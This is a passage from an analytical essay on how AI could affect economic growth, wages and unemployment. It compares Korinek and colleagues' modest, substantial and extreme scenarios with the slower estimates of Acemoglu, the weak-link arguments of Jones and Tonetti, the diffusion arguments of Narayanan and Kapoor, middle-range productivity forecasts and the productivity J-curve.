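By the working lines in the previous section, the modest scenario is on the slow path. The substantial scenario is on the manageable path, because AI adds 2.5 to 3 percentage points to annual growth in the scenario's last two years. Even so, growth of 5.4 percent would exceed the 4.7 percent of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom, and the labour share would fall almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980.

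In the extreme scenario, which is on the runaway path, AI adds more than 13 percentage points to growth in the final year and puts about 5 percent of all adults out of work.

In that scenario, workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, takes this as support for his argument that labour income need not fall when labour's share does. That is right for the total, but cognitive workers' combined pay falls by 31 percent, while other workers' combined pay rises by nearly the same amount.

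The economy could afford to compensate the people who lose income. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring cognitive workers' income would take about 9 percent of GDP, close to the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, and that everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off. No government has ever made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

The unemployment figures are less secure than the GDP figures because they depend on how easily a displaced office worker can find a job in another occupation, such as nursing or construction. In ordinary times, about one in five unemployed cognitive workers who find a job find it outside cognitive work. The substantial and extreme scenarios assume that making this move becomes two and four times as hard, respectively. Korinek and colleagues say they cannot precisely estimate how much harder it would become,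 because AI has not yet displaced many people.

Unemployment also depends on how quickly pay adjusts. If cognitive wages in the extreme scenario could fall freely, they would end up 42 percent below the no-AI path, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages hardly adjusted, they would end up 3 percent above that path, with unemployment at 24 percent. A low unemployment rate is therefore weak evidence that workers are coping, unless their wages are holding up too.

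### Which inputs matter most

Doubling the affected share, diffusion or the gain per task doubles the TFP gain, so all three matter equally. If only one of them rises from its value in the substantial scenario to its value in the extreme scenario, the TFP gain is at most 5.8 percent. The extreme scenario reaches 14.4 percent only because AI becomes more capable, more widely used and more productive at the same time.

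Different inputs have different effects on GDP and wages. The table below starts from the substantial scenario and changes one input at a time, first to its modest value and then to its extreme value. For simplicity, the calculation assumes full employment and leaves out AI's small effect on research. Under these assumptions, the unchanged scenario puts GDP 8.9 percent and average wages 1.7 percent above the no-AI path.

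| Input changed | GDP gain, modest value | GDP gain, extreme value | Wage gain, modest value | Wage gain, extreme value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share | 5.8 | 15.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Diffusion | 4.3 | 13.8 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Gain per task | 7.8 | 11.1 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| Automation share | 7.4 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| New tasks per task automated | 6.9 | 10.9 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

GDP depends mostly on how much work AI does, and average wages depend mostly on how much cheaper it makes that work. If AI spreads quickly but cuts the cost of each task only a little, GDP will grow well and wages will barely change.

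More automation and fewer new tasks raise GDP, because they draw in more capital, but they lower wages. In the table, moving from the substantial to the modest automation share lowers GDP by 1.5 points and raises the wage gain from 1.7 to 2.6 percent. The automation share is therefore an attractive target for policy. Peter McCrory, one of the model's builders, told a Harvard forum that his team was exploring whether Anthropic could steer its technology toward augmenting workers, but that he did not know whether this was possible (*Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026).

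The starting labour share matters less. The model uses the conventional 60 percent, but Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports a record low of 53 percent for the second quarter of 2026. Using 53 percent in the simple rule makes every TFP gain about an eighth smaller.

A more serious uncertainty is how much more of a task firms buy when it becomes cheaper. In the model, a 10 percent fall in price raises the quantity by about 5 percent, so cheaper cognitive work needs fewer people. Published estimates of this response vary widely, and some are more than twice as high. If firms ordered far more software when it became cheaper, the number of programmers whom AI only assists could grow. Anthropic's public summary, *What will our economic future look like?*, reports that some of the economists who reviewed the model doubted that the exposed occupations would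 shrink at all.

### When the scenarios separate

All three scenarios use the same affected share and diffusion in mid-2026. The affected share is 0.14, based on the tasks for which people in each occupation make significant use of Claude at work. The measure counts assistance at half weight and averages 0.22 in cognitive occupations and 0.01 elsewhere.

Diffusion starts at 0.10. A Census Bureau survey found that 18 percent of American firms, employing 32 percent of workers, used AI in late 2025. Korinek and colleagues chose a lower number because a firm that uses AI typically uses it for only a few tasks, and not every time it does them.

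Multiplying 0.14 by 0.10 gives AI a part in 1.4 percent of the economy's work. With a gain per task of 0.35, the simple rule puts the TFP effect so far at 0.3 percent. From there, the affected share and diffusion each follow an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limit. Working through those curves gives the following shares of the economy's work done with AI, in percent:

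| | Mid-2026 | Start of 2027 | Start of 2028 | Start of 2029 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 4 |
| Substantial | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 12 |
| Extreme | 1.4 | 2.6 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 30 |

At the start of 2027, the shares in the modest and extreme scenarios differ by only one percentage point. A year later the extreme share is more than three times the modest one, but the simple rule still gives TFP effects of only 0.4 percent in the modest scenario and 2.7 percent in the extreme one. GDP diverges almost entirely after 2027. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will reveal how fast capability, use and productivity gains are growing. That is plausible for AI use, but the difference between the scenarios will take longer to appear in GDP.

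Errors in the starting values also make early readings harder to interpret. If diffusion in mid-2026 was 0.20, AI already had a part in 2.8 percent of work, more than the extreme scenario implies for the start of 2027. The true figure may well be higher than 1.4 percent. Economists in the Karger survey worked from an estimate that generative AI already assisted with about 3 percent of working hours in 2024, although an hour with some help from AI is a looser measure than a task done with it. Growth in AI use between surveys is therefore better evidence than its level, provided the question stays the same.

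### What the public expects

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about the model's inputs. Respondents estimated when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. They also estimated how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find a job in a new occupation.

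The typical respondent expected AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030. The researchers converted this to an affected share of 0.44, close to the extreme scenario's 0.5. The other typical answers were more moderate: people would use AI for 40 percent of what it could do, about half of that use would be automation, and a displaced worker would need about eight months to find new work, compared with the normal three.

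The researchers took the 3,259 people who answered all five questions and ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path and unemployment of 4.6 percent. The middle half of the GDP results ranged from 3 to 19 percent. The researchers did not ask anyone to forecast GDP or unemployment directly. Anthropic says about 10 percent of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario.

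The result depends heavily on how the survey measured capability. Cognitive workers' median estimate was that 27 percent of their own working time would go to tasks AI could do about as well by 2030, but their answers about the eight tasks implied 71 percent. Using 27 percent for all cognitive work would lower the affected share from 0.44 to about 0.17 and the TFP gain from 4.6 to 1.8 percent. People may underestimate the threat to their own jobs, but they know those jobs much better than they know contract law or laboratory science. The survey therefore does not provide independent support for the substantial scenario.

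### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that someone buys everything the economy can produce. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, objects that large job losses would normally reduce consumer spending, which would lead to more job losses. This feedback eliminates most of the expected growth in the British government's Transformation Economy scenario. Leaving it out probably makes the extreme scenario's GDP too high and its unemployment too low, unless the government supports incomes or capital owners spend much of what they gain. The model also leaves out spending on data centres, which raises demand while construction lasts.

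A financial crisis could make the fall in spending worse. In a hypothetical scenario from a widely read essay by Citrini, unemployment is 10.2 percent in June 2028 and American share prices are 38 percent below their peak, after AI has destroyed white-collar jobs and the profits of many companies. That unemployment rate is close to the extreme scenario's 11.9 percent, but the economy in Citrini's scenario is collapsing instead of booming.

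The blogger thezvi argues in *Citrini's Scenario Is A Great But Deeply Flawed Thought Experiment* that the available computing power could not support AI spreading as fast as the scenario assumes. He also thinks the scenario underestimates how much AI would stimulate the economy and unrealistically assumes the government would do nothing. These are good reasons to doubt the date, but they don't remove the danger. The model depends on investors continuing to pay for trillions of dollars of equipment, and a market crash would make them much less willing.

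The scenarios also leave out robots. In the extreme scenario, wages outside cognitive work rise by a third because builders and nurses become scarce while AI makes everything else cheaper. Capable robots would raise output further, but they would also take some of the jobs that displaced office workers are supposed to move into. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for this reason.

The model also understates the personal cost of changing jobs. In it, an accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, but displaced workers in past studies took pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent when they found new work.

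The model also leaves out any feedback loop from better AI to faster AI research, because its users set the path of AI's capabilities. More than one reviewer thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes another model, GATE, in which growth above 30 percent a year requires AI to automate roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. In the first model's extreme scenario, AI automates 27 percent of tasks and growth reaches about half that rate. In both models, growth can far exceed anything in modern experience well before AI automates everything. But both rest on assumptions about economies nobody has observed, and Epoch AI considers some of GATE's results too aggressive to be plausible.

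Other economists doubt that the extreme scenario could happen by 2030. Ben Moll commented on a draft of the model, and its treatment of capital is based on his research. According to Nolan, he argues that a growth explosion needs five things to go right. Automation must spread far faster than past technologies did, and AI must start improving itself through automated research. People must keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap, and there must be enough demand for all the new output. Finally, there must be no major cyber incident that destroys trust and investment. The extreme scenario assumes the rapid spread and the improvement in AI, and the model doesn't include a demand shortage or a cyber crisis.

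Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. That is still 2 to 3 percentage points above the no-AI path, so their baseline fits the manageable path rather than the slow one.

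## The case for the slow path

Many economists expect less from AI than Moll and Imas do. Some think it will save money on only a small part of the economy's work. Others expect the tasks AI cannot do to hold back everything else, and others expect firms to take decades to put it to use. Any of these arguments could be right even if the others are wrong, and not all of them lead to the slow path, on which AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth.

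### Few tasks pay

The best-known low estimate is Daron Acemoglu's, in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize, applies Hulten's rule from the previous section. He needs four numbers:

1. AI can do or help with about 20 percent of the economy's work.
2. Within ten years, using AI will be profitable for 23 percent of that, or 4.6 percent of all work.
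3. On those tasks, AI cuts labour costs by about 27 percent.
4. Labour makes up 57 percent of what those tasks cost, so their total cost falls by 15.4 percent.

A saving of 15.4 percent on 4.6 percent of the economy raises total factor productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes that result from Acemoglu's first draft. He later lowered it to 0.66 percent, or 0.53 percent after allowing for harder tasks, according to Infobae's *El Nobel de Economía, Daron Acemoglu, no cree los empleados sean reemplazados* (2026). He puts the effect on GDP at about 1.5 percent after ten years.

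The allowance for harder tasks is needed because early experiments mostly tested AI on work that is easy to learn and easy to check. Acemoglu expects smaller savings where success depends on context and nobody can measure it objectively. He points out that a job is a chain of different activities. AI might process an X-ray technician's images, but the technician also takes patient histories, organises records and talks to colleagues. Acemoglu has used dictation software since 1997, and Inc. Russia recounts his experience with a version advertised as 99 percent accurate. Errors in the remaining 1 percent could change the meaning of a sentence, so he had to reread every message.

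The first two numbers are the most outdated. The 20 percent comes from a 2023 study of what language models could do. Korinek and colleagues measured actual use of Claude and found that the affected share was already 14 percent in mid-2026, counting assistance at half weight. Acemoglu acknowledges that models have improved faster than he expected. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a custom system. A language model is ready to use and costs little per task, so AI should be cost-effective for a larger share of office work.

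The exposed share also depends on how researchers define it. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) reruns Acemoglu's framework with newer data and counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. Under such a rule, a small improvement in AI can change a whole occupation's classification from unexposed to exposed.

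The 27 percent saving has held up better, since the field trials behind Korinek and colleagues' model support savings of 26 to 36 percent. It may still grow. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, a 2025 experiment with consulting, data analysis and management tasks, found that each year of progress in AI models cut task time by 8 percent. Ten more years at that pace would raise the saving from 27 to 68 percent, though it is bold to extrapolate ten years from one experiment.

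The table below replaces Acemoglu's inputs one at a time and then together, keeping labour at 57 percent of costs. The new values for the first two columns come from the substantial scenario in the previous section, so they are assumptions too.

| | Work exposed, percent | Part of it where AI pays, percent | Labour saving, percent | TFP gain over ten years, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20 | 23 | 27 | 0.7 |
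| More work exposed | 30 | 23 | 27 | 1.1 |
| AI pays more often | 20 | 40 | 27 | 1.2 |
| Larger saving | 20 | 23 | 36 | 0.9 |
| All three changes | 30 | 40 | 36 | 2.5 |
| All three, with the saving at 68 percent | 30 | 40 | 68 | 4.7 |

Each change alone has only a small effect on the estimate, but together they more than triple it. In Acemoglu's figures, GDP rises by about twice as much as TFP. A TFP gain of 2.5 percent would therefore add about half a point a year to GDP growth, the boundary between the slow and manageable paths. If firms reached the same point by 2030, the annual effect would be more than twice as large. The low estimate depends on the ten-year timeline at least as much as on the size of the savings.

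Other economists have used similar methods and found much more. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices in 2024 and arrived at 0.7 points a year, ten times his figure, as the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) note in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

So far, though, the data are closer to Acemoglu's forecast. Klement's *High hopes* describes a survey of more than 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, they reported that AI had raised productivity by about 0.3 percent in three years, which matches the simple rule's figure for mid-2026 and is only slightly above Acemoglu's pace. They expect 1.4 percent over the next three years, which is still just under half a point a year, and executives' expectations are a weak guide to what their firms will achieve.

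Time saved on a task may also never become extra output. A clerk who finishes a report an hour early might take it easy that afternoon instead of doing more work. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites Humlum and Vestergaard's study of Danish administrative records, which found that adopting chatbots had only small effects on workers' earnings and hours.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the channels that matter most. His formula counts only the savings from doing existing tasks more cheaply, and new products and faster research would add to these. Acemoglu agrees that AI's real potential lies in things people could not do before, but he doubts that the industry is building them. His number is best read as an estimate of what AI saves on present work. It is reasonable for the first few years but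 probably too low as a forecast for 2034.

### Weak links

Even if AI spread far beyond 5 percent of work and cut the cost of whole tasks to zero, output might rise surprisingly little, because most production requires many tasks together.

Economists measure how well one task can make up for another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If σ is 0, production follows a fixed recipe, and extra flour without extra eggs makes no more cake. If σ is 1 or above, unlimited flour would be enough to make unlimited cake. Korinek and colleagues use a σ of 0.5 in their model.

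Now let a share *s* of the economy's work become free, and let the people who did it move to the remaining tasks. If σ is below 1, output per worker rises by the factor

(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If s = 0.2, 20 workers in every 100 join the other 80. With σ close to 0, the remaining tasks limit output, and 100 people now do what 80 did, so output rises by a factor of 100/80, or 1.25. With σ at 0.5, the economy can also use more of the free tasks in place of some of the scarce ones, which raises output by another factor of 1.25, for a total of 1.56. If the 20 workers found no other work, the first gain would disappear, and output would rise by a factor of 1.25 with σ at 0.5 and not at all with σ close to 0.

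| Share of work that becomes free | σ close to 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, displaced workers idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.56 | 1.10 |
| 50 percent | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 1.35 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 27 | 100 | 2.7 |
| 99 percent | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 7.2 |

As *s* approaches 1, the factor grows without limit. Raising *s* from 98 to 99 percent at least doubles output if workers can move, a larger gain than the first 20 percent brings. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains come late.

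They may never come if people always have to do some of the work. The economist William Baumol explained why in the 1960s. A string quartet still takes four players half an hour to perform, as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now produces many times as much. Musicians' pay has to rise with factory pay to keep people playing, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. A growing share of spending goes to work that has not become more productive, and that work increasingly determines how fast the economy grows.

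Jones and Tonetti describe an economy in which AI does 95 percent of tasks without limit but people always do the rest, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or rewiring an old building. Output rises greatly, but growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the last 5 percent, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a percent a year.

They set σ to 0.3. Studies of how easily firms replace workers with equipment mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model the value for tasks must be lower than the value for workers and equipment. They also note that the share of American business income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought enough more of it to raise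 that share.

This evidence comes from decades in which machines took over tasks a few at a time. Over longer periods, businesses can also find ways around a scarce task. Grocers, for example, put goods on open shelves for customers to fetch themselves, rather than automating the clerk who had fetched them from behind the counter. If AI prompts many redesigns like that, σ will turn out higher than past data suggest, and the results are very sensitive to σ.

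Software is about 2 percent of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that making it free and unlimited would raise output by less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3. Cognitive work is a third of GDP, and making all of it free would raise output by 18 percent with the same σ. If σ were 0.75, output would more than triple. In the 18 percent case, the displaced office workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and the stock of equipment stayed the same, output would rise by nearly half, by the same formula.

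Even an 18 percent gain is too large for the slow path unless it takes a long time. Over ten years it adds about 1.7 points a year to growth, which is well within the manageable range, but over four years it adds more than 4 points a year, which is on the runaway path. Weak links limit how much AI can add in total, and people who cite them as a reason to expect slow growth usually also assume that automation takes decades.

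Jones and Tonetti use simulations to show how much that assumption matters. They reconstruct the history of automation and find that, if firms had automated nothing new after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth up to 2023. They then project automation forward at two speeds. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In that scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

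The second simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are too early. Both simulations also rest on a shaky history of automation, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated by which year. Across the business sector, they estimate that machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, that gap could be as small as 0.1 points.

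Critics mostly accept that bottlenecks limit growth, but dispute how strongly they do so or when automation will come. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously each takes bottlenecks. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, because it expects automation to come earlier. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through the economy fast enough.

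### Slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take a long time to move from the laboratory into the economy. They divide this process into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as a better language model. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process by which use grows, often while organisations, habits and laws change. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, illustrates the stages with legal work. A new model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion means getting law firms in general to use the tool.

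Fast progress at the first stage need not speed up the later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems used decades-old statistical methods. People who make important decisions want a model they can understand and test, and newer methods are harder to check.

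The medical software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. That was an excellent predictor in past records, but it was no help in warning doctors about patients they had not yet diagnosed.

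Regulators add their own checks, and learning by trial and error is slow when errors hurt people. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars gathered better data, but the process took more than two decades because developers could expand testing only as fast as safety allowed.

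Ordinary offices have milder versions of these problems. Much of a firm's knowledge is in employees' heads, and firms may not want to share private data with an AI company. Each firm may have to work out for itself how to use AI. People also adopt tools long before they rely on them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

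They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades, though their view is often taken to mean that AI will not matter much. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan discussed AI automating increasingly large parts of people's occupations. A change that large need not stay on the slow path, even if it is gradual. Anything that raises output by more than about 22 percent over forty years adds more than half a percentage point a year to growth, on average. Most of the gain would probably come in the middle of those forty years, so the economy could look slow in 2030 and be on the manageable path a decade later.

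One objection is that AI reaches many office workers as an update to the email, spreadsheet and customer-service programs their employers already pay for, so equipment costs should delay it less than they delayed electricity. But Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between having a tool and using it, and a survey that Klement describes supports the distinction. It found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but that average use was an hour and a half a week.

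AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, may weaken the argument more. Much of the cost of adopting software comes from connecting it to older systems, moving data and rewriting procedures. An agent that can program could do some of that work. If so, better models would speed up diffusion directly, and AI would also be profitable for more of the tasks in Acemoglu's calculation. An agent might even have noticed the antibiotics problem in the sepsis tool. It still could not approve its own use in a hospital, accept legal liability or learn what nobody has written down. The delay would therefore shrink most in office work that is easy to check, and least in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous.

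The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects the argument more completely. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself, producing systems capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that their reasoning holds however fast AI methods improve, because the effects come from deployment. That answer is convincing for hospitals, where even a brilliant system needs approval before it can be used, but weaker where a new company built around AI could undercut established firms without waiting for them to reorganise.

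### What would count against each argument

Acemoglu expects AI to take over about 5 percent of work by the mid-2030s. By Korinek and colleagues' figures, AI was involved in 1.4 percent of work in mid-2026, and the share passes 5 percent during 2028 in their substantial scenario. Acemoglu's estimate would be wrong if that happened and savings stayed near 27 percent as AI moved into harder tasks. If savings shrank as use grew, that would support his estimate.

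He also offers his own test in Business Today's *Don't be taken by the hype* (2025), where he says he expects no current occupation to disappear within five or ten years. If several did disappear, that would count heavily against his view, but their survival would prove little, because an occupation can lose most of its workers and still exist. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka abartılıyor mu?*, he thinks a real leap would require systems close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He thinks present models read social situations poorly and lack judgment. If models came to do work that needs these skills reliably, that would undermine his reasons before any productivity figures did.

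If the weak-link argument is right and σ is well below 1, the share of spending that goes to translation or routine programming should fall as AI makes them cheaper, as it did for computers. A rising share across many such tasks would suggest that σ is above 1 and that cheap AI can make up for scarce human work. The comparison has to follow the same tasks over time, because total spending on AI can also rise when AI takes on new ones. Robots that could rewire buildings or care for patients would be a different kind of evidence, because they would leave σ unchanged but remove some of the last weak links, where the gains are largest.

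The key measure for slow diffusion is the time between a new ability's appearance and its routine use, with use counted in hours worked rather than numbers of users. A lag of one or two years across ordinary offices would be far shorter than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The comparison with electricity would also no longer hold if agents handled most of the installation and firms gained without reorganising. The argument is strongest for hospitals, and it would have failed even there if they came to rely on new systems within a year or two of release.

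## The case for powerful but manageable change

People who expect the manageable path claim both that AI will have a large effect on output and that displaced workers will find other jobs fast enough. Either claim could be true without the other. Growth estimates bear on the first, and the history of labour markets bears on the second.

### How large the effect might be

Most of the middle estimates have AI adding between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. They differ partly because some measure labour productivity and others total factor productivity (TFP). Labour productivity rises by more than TFP because higher TFP attracts investment. *Miracle or Myth?*, a 2024 OECD paper, estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. At that ratio, AI has to add about a third of a point to annual TFP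 growth to take the economy off the slow path.

One of the two estimates in Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024) assumes that AI will bring a boom like earlier ones. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe when electricity spread in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom. This method includes the effects of new products and better-organised firms, which task-by-task estimates miss. But it takes for granted that AI belongs in the same class as electricity and the computer.

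Their second estimate uses Acemoglu's formula with larger inputs. They assume that AI can help with 60 percent of work instead of 20, that using it is profitable for 50 percent of that work instead of 23, and that it cuts labour costs by 40 percent instead of 27. Together, these changes multiply his result by almost ten (3 × 2.2 × 1.5), to 0.68 percentage points of TFP growth a year.

The 60 percent figure matters most and has the weakest support. It comes from a study that rated the abilities each job requires, while studies that rated individual tasks found just under 20 percent. Using 20 percent and keeping the other inputs unchanged reduces the estimate to 0.23 points. The true share is probably between the two, since it had already reached 14 percent by mid-2026.

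Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, estimate productivity gains industry by industry. They assume that AI makes exposed tasks 30 percent more productive. In finance, software and professional services, 50 to 80 percent of tasks are exposed, compared with 10 to 30 percent in farming, mining and construction. They then consider three scenarios, in which AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, at the speed of computers and the internet, or as fast as mobile phones.

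In the United States, AI adds 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth if it spreads like electricity, and 1.3 points if it spreads like mobile phones and firms build more software around it. The first figure is just inside the slow path and the second is well inside the manageable one. Even 0.4 points would be noticeable, because labour productivity in the G7 countries grew by only 0.6 percent a year from 2014 to 2023, according to Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026). Like Acemoglu's 20 percent, the exposure ratings date from 2023 and are probably too low.

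*Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) extends the method to 65 American industries and finds a TFP gain of up to 0.9 percentage points a year. It also tests whether industries that AI barely helps would hold back the rest, as Baumol's argument predicts. That drag stays small if workers and capital can move freely between industries, or if customers readily switch to whatever becomes cheaper. The size of the gain therefore depends partly on how well the labour market adjusts.

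The best-known estimate from a bank has a stronger dependence of this kind. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs calculate that AI could automate a quarter of American work. They assume that it replaces workers in jobs where at least half of the tasks are exposed to automation, which make up 7 percent of employment, and assists workers in another 63 percent. They estimate that this would raise annual labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points for ten years. Part of this gain is what the replaced workers produce after they find new jobs.

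Those ten years begin only after most businesses have adopted AI. *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, by the same Goldman Sachs team, puts the boost to American growth at 0.4 percentage points by 2034. The 1.5-point estimate is therefore a poor guide to growth this decade.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, treat AI as a better way of making software, designs and other knowledge that firms invest in. They base their projections on what such investment already contributes, rather than on task ratings. Their central estimates are up to 1 point a year for the United States and about 0.3 for Europe. They expect AI to act faster than steam did because software production and delivery already make up about 4 percent of GDP in some economies, a share that steam engine production took roughly a century to reach.

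They also argue that AI is already visible in the statistics, because software accounted for half of American labour productivity growth from 2017 to 2024. That figure covers all software, and most of the period came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. It shows that software can raise productivity across the economy, but it is little evidence of how much AI contributed.

| Estimate | Method | Points added to annual US growth | Measure |
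|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and Bunel | Earlier technology booms | 0.8 to 1.3 | Productivity |
| Aghion and Bunel | Tasks | 0.07 to 1.24, central 0.68 | TFP |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | Tasks, by industry | 0.4 to 1.3 | Labour productivity |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | Tasks, by industry | Up to 0.9 | TFP |
| Hatzius and colleagues | Tasks, after wide adoption | Just under 1.5 | Labour productivity |
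| Bontadini and colleagues | Investment in knowledge | Up to 1 | Labour productivity |

Not all recent estimates have risen. According to BMO, a Canadian bank, the Congressional Budget Office assumes only 0.1 points of TFP growth a year, and Anthropic lowered its estimate for labour productivity from 1.8 points to between 1.0 and 1.2 in early 2026. Agreement among the middle estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use the same formula and the same few experiments. But these estimates leave out AI that can do everything a person can, and they point to growth of about 3 percent rather than 30, according to AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025). If AI spreads at least as fast as computers did, an effect of half a point or more seems more likely than not.

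### Why the gains may arrive late

The executives in Klement's survey reported a productivity gain of only 0.3 percent over three years. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes one way a large effect could follow such a weak start. To benefit from a general-purpose technology, firms have to redesign procedures, organise data and train staff. This work is an investment because it raises output for years. Statisticians count the hours spent on it but mostly leave out what those hours produce.

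Imagine a firm with 100 workers who each produce one unit of output a year. For two years, ten of them stop their ordinary work to reorganise the firm around AI. Each year of reorganising makes everyone's ordinary work more productive the year after.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers reorganising | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Output of each other worker | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
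| Measured output | 100 | 90 | 95.4 | 112 |
| Output including the reorganisation | 100 | 100 | 105.4 | 112 |

The last row values each reorganiser's work at one unit. In the official figures, productivity falls by 10 percent in year 1, then rises by 6 percent in year 2 and 17 percent in year 3, tracing a J on a graph. With the reorganisation included, productivity is flat in year 1 and then grows by 5 to 6 percent a year. The official figures miss the investment while it is under way and exaggerate the improvement when ten people return to ordinary work.

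Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the unmeasured investment that accompanied computers and software. With it included, American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than in the official figures.

Early signs suggest that AI investment raises productivity after a delay. ITIF summarises a 2026 working paper by Babina and colleagues that followed American firms from 2018 to 2024. Firms whose share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster saw total factor productivity grow by 7.5 percentage points more over the six years. However, well-run firms may hire more AI specialists anyway, and some of the gain may have come at competitors' expense.

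The J-curve is easy to misuse, because weak productivity figures also fit a technology that does very little. A rough calculation limits how much weak growth it can explain. For uncounted investment to hide half a percentage point of growth for one year, American firms would have to increase it by about $160 billion. If this went on for three years, their annual uncounted investment would have to end up nearly half a trillion dollars higher than at the start. Reorganisation on that scale would show up in staffing and consultants' fees, even if GDP did not count it.

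### Displacement and normal turnover

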